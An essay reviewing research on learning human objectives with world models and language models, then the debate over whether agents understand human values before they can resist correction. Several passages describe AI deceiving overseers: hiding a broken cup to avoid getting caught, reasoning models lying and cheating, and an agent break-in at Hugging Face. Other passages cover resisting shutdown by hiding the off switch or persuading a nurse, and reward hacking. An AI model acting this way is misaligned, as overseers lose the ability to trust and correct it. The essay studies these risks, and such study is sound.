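*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of asking people about imagined behaviour. In its method, ReQueST, the user labels each step of a clip as good, unsafe or neutral instead of making comparisons. The main contribution was a way to choose the clips. ReQueST searches its world model for four kinds of behaviour: those on which several copies of the reward model disagree, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like anything the user has already labelled. Clips with a high predicted reward can reveal errors in the reward model before a planner exploits them.

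Reddy and colleagues use the example of a runaway train to illustrate the choice of questions. One person wants as few deaths as possible, and another refuses to steer the train toward anybody. The two agree whenever one track is empty or the train is already on the track with fewer people. A program that asks only about such cases can't tell which view its user holds. It needs to ask about a train heading for five people with one person on the other track, even if no such case has ever occurred.

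In one test of ReQueST, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It trained in a corner far from the trap but started the test right beside it. ReQueST had collected feedback on imagined positions near the trap, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents trained only with labels on real behaviour failed 75% of the time. The feedback came from a program that knew the true rewards, so the experiment didn't test whether people could provide it.

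*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the method with people. Twenty contractors explored a simulated arena for a total of 160 hours to provide data for a world model. Contractors then spent another 10 hours watching clips generated by the model and drawing a curve for each one to show how good every moment was. The resulting agent collected an average of two of the arena's three apples. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls off the edge than standard reinforcement learning, even counting the contractors' own falls.

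The researchers had asked for curves that rose as the agent approached an apple, so the best plan would have been to walk up to an apple and stand next to it forever. Even with human feedback, someone had to notice this small mistake in the request. The researchers fixed it with a hand-written bonus of 100 for moments when a nearby apple suddenly disappeared, which meant that the agent had eaten it.

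### Preferences with reasons

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, also asked people for the reasons for their choices. They used a car-racing video game in which the car should cover as much track as possible and stay off the grass, and a harder version with potholes and other cars. They trained a world model on 600 recorded games, or 800 for the version with other cars. A person then drove inside the world model for about five minutes, making some mistakes on purpose. The clips came from these imagined drives.

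For each pair of clips, the person first judged whether each one was safe. If only one was safe, it won automatically. If both were, the person chose the better one or called it a tie. The winner's training target was 1 if safety decided the comparison and 0.75 if another factor did, such as speed. With a target of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the clips' total rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.1, so training stops increasing the difference at that point. With a target of 1, a larger difference always lowers the loss. The reward model therefore learns to put safety ahead of speed.

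The table shows how much feedback each method needed to produce its best driver in the simpler game. The researchers ran ReQueST with a person giving the labels.

| Feedback | Answers | Time spent answering |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST: labels on clips found by the program | 3,675 | 102 minutes |
| Labels on clips that a person drove | 2,205 | 61 minutes |
| Comparisons | 500 | 59 minutes |
| Comparisons, with ties allowed | 500 | 62 minutes |
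| Comparisons with safety reasons | 500 | 66 minutes |

ReQueST also needed about four hours of computing to find its clips. In the harder game, comparisons with reasons took 1,000 answers when there were only potholes and 1,500 when there were also cars.

An agent trained by standard reinforcement learning spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while it learned. The methods in the table spent none, because their agents learned entirely inside the world model. But the recorded games deliberately included some unsafe driving so that the world model would learn what happens on grass. With a real car, somebody would have had to do that driving or already have recordings of it.

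The car trained on reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than the cars trained on comparisons alone. It also slowed down for bends, and scored significantly lower than the car trained on comparisons with ties. When a second person answered the questions, the resulting car never touched the grass in ten test games and scored 2,086 on average. The standard agent, which had access to the game's rewards, scored about 2,800.

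Somebody still had to choose how much each kind of danger counted. When Kazantzidis and colleagues lowered the target for grass from 1 to 0.98 in the harder game, the car hit no other cars and very few potholes but drove on the grass more often. When they lowered the target for collisions, the car also hit more potholes because other cars knocked it into them.

The two people gave conflicting answers to 2% of the questions that involved danger and 23% of the others, not counting those that either of them skipped. Both skipped 172 of the 600 questions, some because the clips were ambiguous and some because the world model had generated nonsense. People would probably disagree much more about behavior in a household than about driving, because in a household they differ over what counts as harm as well as over matters of style.

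### Where the preference is stored

In all these systems, human feedback changes only the reward model, which can use only information already in the latent state. If the encoder leaves out people's expressions, no number of comparisons will teach the robot to avoid plans that embarrass someone.

The learned preference can also be very narrow. After training, Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colours in the racing game. The car still drove well when they changed only the grass or only the road, but much worse when they changed both. They think the reward model had learned to reward staying on grey and avoiding green. A person who marked those clips as unsafe would also object to driving into people on grey paving stones, but the reward model wouldn't learn that from 500 answers about a racetrack.

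Comparisons can also make the world model more realistic, as in RENEW, though this doesn't teach it what people want. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula but replace each clip's total reward with the logarithm of the probability that the world model assigns to that clip. When learning from scratch, this method needed about a million comparisons to reach roughly the accuracy that 1,000 recorded transitions gave. Each comparison carries at most one bit of information, so comparisons are more useful for adjusting a reward than for learning how a whole world works.

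### Connecting V-JEPA 2 to a language model

A language model could supply much broader knowledge of what people mind, because it has learned from far more than 500 answers. Assran and colleagues connected one to V-JEPA 2, the video model behind their robot arm, so that it could answer questions about videos. A small network called a projector converts the video encoder's output into the kind of numbers the language model normally receives for words. The researchers first trained only the projector, on captioned images, then trained the system on questions about images, and finally on captions and questions about videos.

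Using 88.5 million examples and the 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1, the system scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, which covers memory and physics, among other things. The best earlier system of similar size listed in the paper scored 82.7%. The new system also led on four other benchmarks, mostly about motion and the order of events, but came second and third on two more general ones.

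To measure how much the video encoder contributed, the researchers froze V-JEPA 2 and three image encoders and paired each with the same language model and training data. V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3%, compared with 49.1% for the best image encoder, even though it had learned without any text and two of the image encoders had learned from captioned pictures. This is good evidence that a latent state learned from video alone can contain a lot that a language model can put into words.

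The benchmarks didn't test whether the system knew what people would object to. If it correctly answered that the woman would be annoyed to find her puzzle in its box, the encoder might have identified only the woman, the puzzle and the box, and the knowledge that she would be annoyed might have come from Llama. The source wouldn't matter if the robot used the answer. But the robot arm's planner doesn't include the language model, and it still chooses actions by minimizing the distance between the predicted result and a goal photograph. A robot built from both parts could therefore explain why she would be upset and still put the puzzle away.

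Language can also become part of what a JEPA predicts. In December 2025, Delong Chen and colleagues at Meta presented VL-JEPA, a model that takes an image or video and a question, and predicts the embedding of the answer's text instead of generating the answer word by word. Training therefore encourages the model to represent whatever the answers mention. If they were mostly about objects and actions, training would still do little to make the model represent what people minded. It would do more if the answers included complaints and apologies.

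### SIMA 2: a language model that acts

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's agent for video games and other virtual worlds. The agent is built from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of the company's language model, and has no separate planner. It receives images of the screen and an instruction, and writes out its reasoning, its replies to the user and its keyboard and mouse commands. Most of its game data came from people playing, and Gemini added written reasoning and dialogue to a smaller set of examples. In its training environments, the agent succeeded at about twice as many tasks as its predecessor, which wasn't built on Gemini, and came close to human players.

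Knowledge from text can affect what SIMA 2 does. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it worked out that this meant the red house and went there. The researchers found that they had to include some of Gemini's original training data when training SIMA 2, to preserve abilities such as dialogue and reasoning. A language model's knowledge of what people value might need similar protection when developers retrain it to act.

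SIMA 2 learned first from examples, then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose completion a program could verify. Suppose one task were to gather wood, and the program checked only whether the agent had collected the wood. An agent that took apart another player's fence would earn the same reward as one that cut down a tree. Gemini's knowledge that people dislike losing their fences would still be in the network, but this part of the training would not reward the agent for using it.

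SIMA 2 can also practise in worlds generated by Genie 3. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Gemini sets a task there and estimates the reward, and the agent's experience helps to train its next version. A language model's judgment therefore shapes the agent's behaviour. However, to calibrate its reward models, the team asked people to rate whether a player had completed the task, or which of two players had done it better. The Decoder reports that SIMA 2 still struggles with long tasks and has a limited memory, so it would probably miss harms that take hours to develop.

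### Making the planner use what the language model knows

In an agent with a separate planner, designers could have the language model score each plan. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that the woman will object if the robot boxes her puzzle and no chance if the robot leaves it. With a weight of 20, the likely objection adds 18 to the penalty for boxing the puzzle, raising it from 3 to 21. The penalty for leaving it stays at 12, so the robot leaves it. The same arrangement could protect the stamp collection and the row of pebbles without a rule for either.

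The closest evidence comes from SayCan, a system that Google researchers presented in 2022. A language model scored how useful each of a robot's skills would be for carrying out an instruction, and a second network estimated whether the skill would work. In a test kitchen, the robot chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of instructions and completed 74%. The language model did not score whether anybody would mind what the robot did. Language models can also take the person's place in comparisons, and *SIMA 2* lists several earlier systems that use them to supply preferences.

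V-JEPA 2's planner evaluates 8,000 possible movements before making one, so a language model that took a second to score each would need more than two hours. Scoring a few coarse plans, such as "dishes out, table bare", would be more practical. The language model would also need to read the predictions. A projector like the one for V-JEPA 2 might make this possible, but Assran and colleagues trained theirs on encodings of real images and videos, and predicted states may differ from those.

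The language model can also write the cost function before planning starts. Wenhao Yu and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2023 with simulated robots. The language model turned an instruction into a reward function, and a planner found movements that scored well on it. This succeeded on about 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the language model combined ready-made skills. In a home, the model could detect the puzzle on the table and add a penalty for moving it, so designers wouldn't need to list everything people care about.

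But Yu and colleagues' planner used a hand-built physics simulator, where the reward function could refer to every object and joint by name. A learned latent state has no such names, so a language model writing a penalty for moving the puzzle would run into the pointers problem. The language model would also have to anticipate the harm. The cost function might have no term for carrying a wet tray over the puzzle if nobody realised until the plan was complete that the robot would have to do this.

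A veto comes after planning, so the language model can respond to the particular plan. In 2025, Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind released ASIMOV, a benchmark of undesirable situations for robots, based partly on hospital injury reports. They asked language models to judge actions using written rules, which they called a constitution. The best result matched human judgments 84.3% of the time, better than with no constitution or one written by people. This is direct evidence that language models can recognise many unacceptable actions, but even the best result was wrong about one time in six. The EgoToM test also showed that models that answer questions about video can recognise what people are doing and still be wrong about what those people believe.

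A veto is also less reliable if the planner proposes another plan after every rejection. Suppose the language model mistakenly approves 5% of objectionable plans, and its mistakes are independent. There is then a 64% chance that it will approve at least one of 20 objectionable plans. The robot would do better to stop after the first few rejections and ask the woman what she would like done with the puzzle.

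## Would such agents understand human values before they could resist correction?

A language model can reject a plan to put somebody's jigsaw back in its box because it learned what people object to before anyone connected it to a robot. If an agent understands people's values while it is still a poor planner, its developers can use that understanding to shape its goals, and they can correct their mistakes. Those mistakes may be permanent if the agent first acquires strategic agency, the ability to plan over long horizons in ways that could include resisting correction.

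### Barnett's claim about GPT-4

By 2023, the language model GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions sensibly, but it couldn't have carried out a month-long plan. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make people more optimistic. He addressed the essay to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. One of them, Nate Soares, had discussed the Disney film *Fantasia* in a 2017 talk. In the film, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Its objective left out everything else Mickey cared about, and Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI. Barnett replied that GPT-4 generally does what people mean, and that he didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at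 filling a cauldron.

His claim was about value identification, the problem of specifying a function that rates how good any outcome is. A system that merely understands values doesn't solve this, because it might lie about them or stay silent. But anyone can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a judgment nearly as good as an average person's. Designers could in principle give that function to a machine, although they would still have to make the machine care about it. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about people, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

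Barnett suspected that MIRI's researchers had thought the problem was hard partly because they expected AI to understand language only shortly before it reached human level, too late to help. One of Eliezer Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI conceded that neither of them had predicted AI would be so good at language so early. A commenter on the essay gave an example of how early understanding helps. When developers train a reward model on people's ratings of a chatbot's answers, they start from a copy of the language model, so the reward model doesn't have to learn from the ratings what an insult is.

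### MIRI's reply

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, answered that he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. The hard part, he said, is getting something into an AI's preferences, and the complexity of human values makes this harder because there is more to put in. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. They would be useful if somebody could build the machine, but they don't make that more likely.

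Another commenter summarised Barnett's point as a short piece of code that would "call GPT and ask it what's good". Someone replied that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short. Others objected that a stranger on the phone would be slow and know nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the agent and share its world model. A household robot would get this benefit only if its language model could read the planner's latent states.

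A more technical objection assumes that training tends to find the simplest goal that fits the data. Suppose that, with a crude world model, it takes 60 bits to specify "what people would endorse" and 50 bits to specify "what people will rate highly". A better world model might reduce these to 30 and 20 bits, but the difference would still be 10 bits. If training favours goals in proportion to 2^(−bits), it would still be 1,024 times as likely to find the wrong goal.

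Yudkowsky is right that understanding doesn't produce motivation by itself. But the argument from order requires only that early understanding gives developers something to build goals from while they can still fix their errors. They can fix those errors only if they notice them. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that highly capable systems trained like today's could learn to act deceptively. If so, good behaviour during training would be weak evidence that the developers had succeeded.

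### The dispute since 2025

Steven Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's cost module, has since offered a different explanation for why language models mostly behave well. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he attributes this to imitation. A model trained to predict what a person would write next can output its prediction, so it copies people's habits along with their skills. Byrnes illustrates this with invented numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained model might produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Training it to predict text raises that to 0.1%, training on ratings to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. In this example, imitation multiplies the probability by 10⁴⁷, and the two later stages together multiply it by 300.

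On this account, the protection weakens as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards success however the model achieves it. Byrnes cites users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. The July break-in at Hugging Face also shows that understanding human values before being able to resist correction guarantees little. The models running OpenAI's agents could very probably have predicted, if asked, that a company would object to a break-in.

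In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes extends this to future systems ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence). He thinks either language models will keep getting their abilities from imitation and never go far beyond human knowledge, or somebody will make them pursue goals so effectively that they lose the protection. A commenter objects that a model built on imitation might keep human-like goals as it becomes better at pursuing them. Byrnes replies with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. To make scientific progress there, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he argues that selecting ideas by results would gradually dilute whatever they had learned from people. This seems plausible over thousands of years, but it gives little evidence about the first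 few, when developers could still intervene.

### The order in four other designs

The table compares four designs. "Evidence" means somebody has built or tested a relevant system, and "argument" means the entry is an inference from how the design works.

| Design | When designers fix the objective | When a model of people appears | When strategic agency appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play planner, such as MuZero | Before training (evidence) | Not needed in two-player games (evidence); elsewhere, once people affect the reward (argument) | Long-range planning within the game comes early (evidence); resisting correction would require training in a world where people can correct it (argument) |
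| Agent driven by curiosity | Before training (evidence) | While it is still learning to predict lifelike behaviour (evidence from simulated spheres); the same for real people (argument) | Possibly early, because control gives it more to explore (argument) |
| Video-trained objective-driven agent | Task goal after video training (evidence); LeCun's intrinsic cost before any learning (argument) | Forecasts of actions during video training (evidence); value understanding later, if at all (argument) | Once the planner can look much further ahead (argument) |
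| Hybrid with a language model | Can be after the language model has learned about people (evidence) | Before the agent starts to act (evidence) | During later training on long tasks (argument) |

The self-play planner is the agent most likely to become able to resist correction before it understands human values. AlphaZero became superhuman at board games without learning anything about people, so a similar agent trained for a wider world might become good at planning before it had any reason to model them. The curious agent might learn about the people around it early because they are interesting to predict, or ignore them because they seem random.

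The video-trained agent resembles a language model in that it can learn about people before it is given goals. V-JEPA 2's robot arm got its goals only after the encoder had learned from video, and by then the encoder already contained some information about what people do next. It is much less certain that such an encoder also learns what people value than that a language model does, but whatever it does learn could be available before the agent can plan far ahead.

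Like the language model, the hybrid understands human values before it can resist correction, at least at first. The main risk is that later training on tasks weakens what the model learned from text, or teaches the agent to succeed without using it.

### A cost function written before any learning

Because LeCun's intrinsic cost is immutable, somebody has to write it before the system has learned anything. Suppose designers finish a care robot's cost function in January, with terms for pressing too hard on people, leaving floors wet and running out of battery. By June, the robot's world model can predict that a man in room 6 will be ashamed if his daughter sees a machine washing him. No term in the cost refers to shame, and the critic can't add one. The system therefore comes to understand human values only after its goal is fixed, even if it does so long before it has strategic agency.

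This is close to what MIRI had warned about. Barnett's essay quotes Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher, on a system that starts with a hand-written utility function. The programmers' imperfect understanding of human values when they wrote it would keep determining the system's behavior long after the system fully understood those values. A year after his essay, Barnett wrote that the old worry concerned goals programmers might hard-code in a language like Python, and that it fits current language models badly. The worry applies fairly well to a hard-wired intrinsic cost. Byrnes expects over-literal machines like Mickey's broom to become a serious problem again if developers return to agents with reward functions written in code.

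One reply is that designers can revise the objective between versions. They could examine the care robot in June, find the part of its latent state that tracks shame, and add a term for it to the objective of next January's model. A robot that plans only a few movements ahead can't stop them. How well this works depends on how many versions they release before one can resist. With annual releases, they would get about ten revisions if it takes ten years to go from clumsy helpers to agents capable of resisting, but only about two if it takes two years.

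Designers could also let the cost take later-learned concepts as input. They might write:

cost = physical terms + w × p(someone would object)

and leave p to a module that they train later. Herd (2024), in *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, proposes something similar, which is to let a system learn representations by any method and then select from them what its goals should be. Bensinger had already considered a version of this idea, in which the first system contains an instruction to adopt good values once it understands them. He objected that programmers have to code the instruction too, and at that point the machine has no idea what they mean by it. Herd's order avoids this objection because the concepts exist before anyone selects them. But the pointers problem remains, and so does the risk that a planner will exploit errors in the chosen concept.

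It would probably be better to train the world model on video first, without goals or control over a body, and then write the intrinsic cost. A cost fixed at that point would prevent drift almost as well as LeCun's, but it would still not reflect anything the agent learned about people later.

### Byrnes on brain-like agents

Byrnes expects the first superintelligence to be what he calls brain-like, an agent that has a world model, a critic and a reward function and learns roughly as he thinks the human brain does. He considers its safety properties closer to MuZero's than to a language model's. Nobody has built such an agent, and he hasn't shown that one will overtake language models, but his argument also applies to much of LeCun's design.

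Byrnes asks the reader to imagine seeing a man called Ahmed join a queue and get an ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wants, and also that queueing leads to ice cream. An observer with no social instincts would join the queue only if he already wanted ice cream. He could understand Ahmed perfectly and have no wish to help him, just as a hunter can use an animal's aims to kill it. Byrnes argues that a brain-like agent would regard people this way by default, because what it learns from watching them goes into its world model, while its desires come from the reward function.

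If he is right, turning predictions of people directly into behaviour protects language models more than the order in which they learned things does. A separate planner doesn't do this. Even if it understood people well before it could plan, that understanding would help only if its developers used it.

Developers might train a classifier on examples of good and bad behaviour and use it as the reward. Byrnes thinks this would fail. Suppose one robot breaks a cup and hides the pieces, and another never breaks it. If the raters see the same tidy kitchen, the classifier rewards both equally, and the first robot learns to avoid getting caught. Developers already use classifiers like this to adjust language models, but they limit how far training can move the model from its imitation of people. When they push harder, the model tends to produce gibberish, which is harmless. A brain-like agent has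 no imitation to stay close to, so the reward has to build its behaviour from scratch. Byrnes expects an agent trained this way to pursue the wrong goal competently.

He also thinks there would be little time to correct it. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) estimates that such systems might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from their first impressive results to superintelligence, and that this would take two years at most. A language model gets much of its ability by copying people, whereas an agent that learns from scratch, like AlphaZero, has to develop its abilities itself. Byrnes argues that most of the difficult research is over by the time such an agent can do anything impressive. He doesn't rule out a single training run that produces impressive results and reaches superintelligence in the same week. If a new version of the care robot were released each year, its designers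 could revise it at most twice in the time he estimates.

Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because he expects designers to write the reward function themselves. He also thinks a good one would look like readable code, and guesses that human compassion and norm-following depend on the genetic equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines. His view is close to LeCun's hope for hard-wired drives, but Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) still treats reward function design as an unsolved problem.

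### Could developers step in before it was too late?

The main argument against Byrnes is that an agent can't outmanoeuvre people until it can model them well. To talk a nurse out of switching it off, the care robot would have to work out what she would believe and what worried her. Results from the game Diplomacy support this, since agents that ignored how people play did much worse against human players. Developers could watch for signs that an agent had learned to model people, then inspect the agent and retrain it, or connect its objective to what it had learned about the nurse's wishes.

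Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives further reasons for optimism in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*. He expects weak versions of any MuZero-like system to come before strong ones, so its abilities wouldn't appear all at once. He also expects developers to use language models as components, which would give the systems knowledge of human values from the start. And he thinks many current safety methods would carry over, including interpretability (working out what a network represents internally) and training on human feedback.

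These are good reasons to expect some warning, but the model of people that developers find might be too narrow for building good goals. The robot could know which excuses work on the night nurse without representing what she would endorse after thinking about it. Some forms of resistance also require very little knowledge of people. A robot could put its off switch on a high shelf after learning only that people press it.

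Even if training passes through the crucial stage in an afternoon, developers can save a copy of the network every few minutes and test the copies before letting any of them act. This requires having the tests ready, and Byrnes urges researchers to prepare test procedures before brain-like systems look important. He adds that an agent that keeps learning might work something out after passing a test, so developers would have to repeat the tests for as long as it was running.

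Today's video-trained agents would be safe subjects for the first such tests. V-JEPA 2's robot arm chooses one movement at a time and can't plan to resist correction, so a mistake in its objective is still easy to fix.
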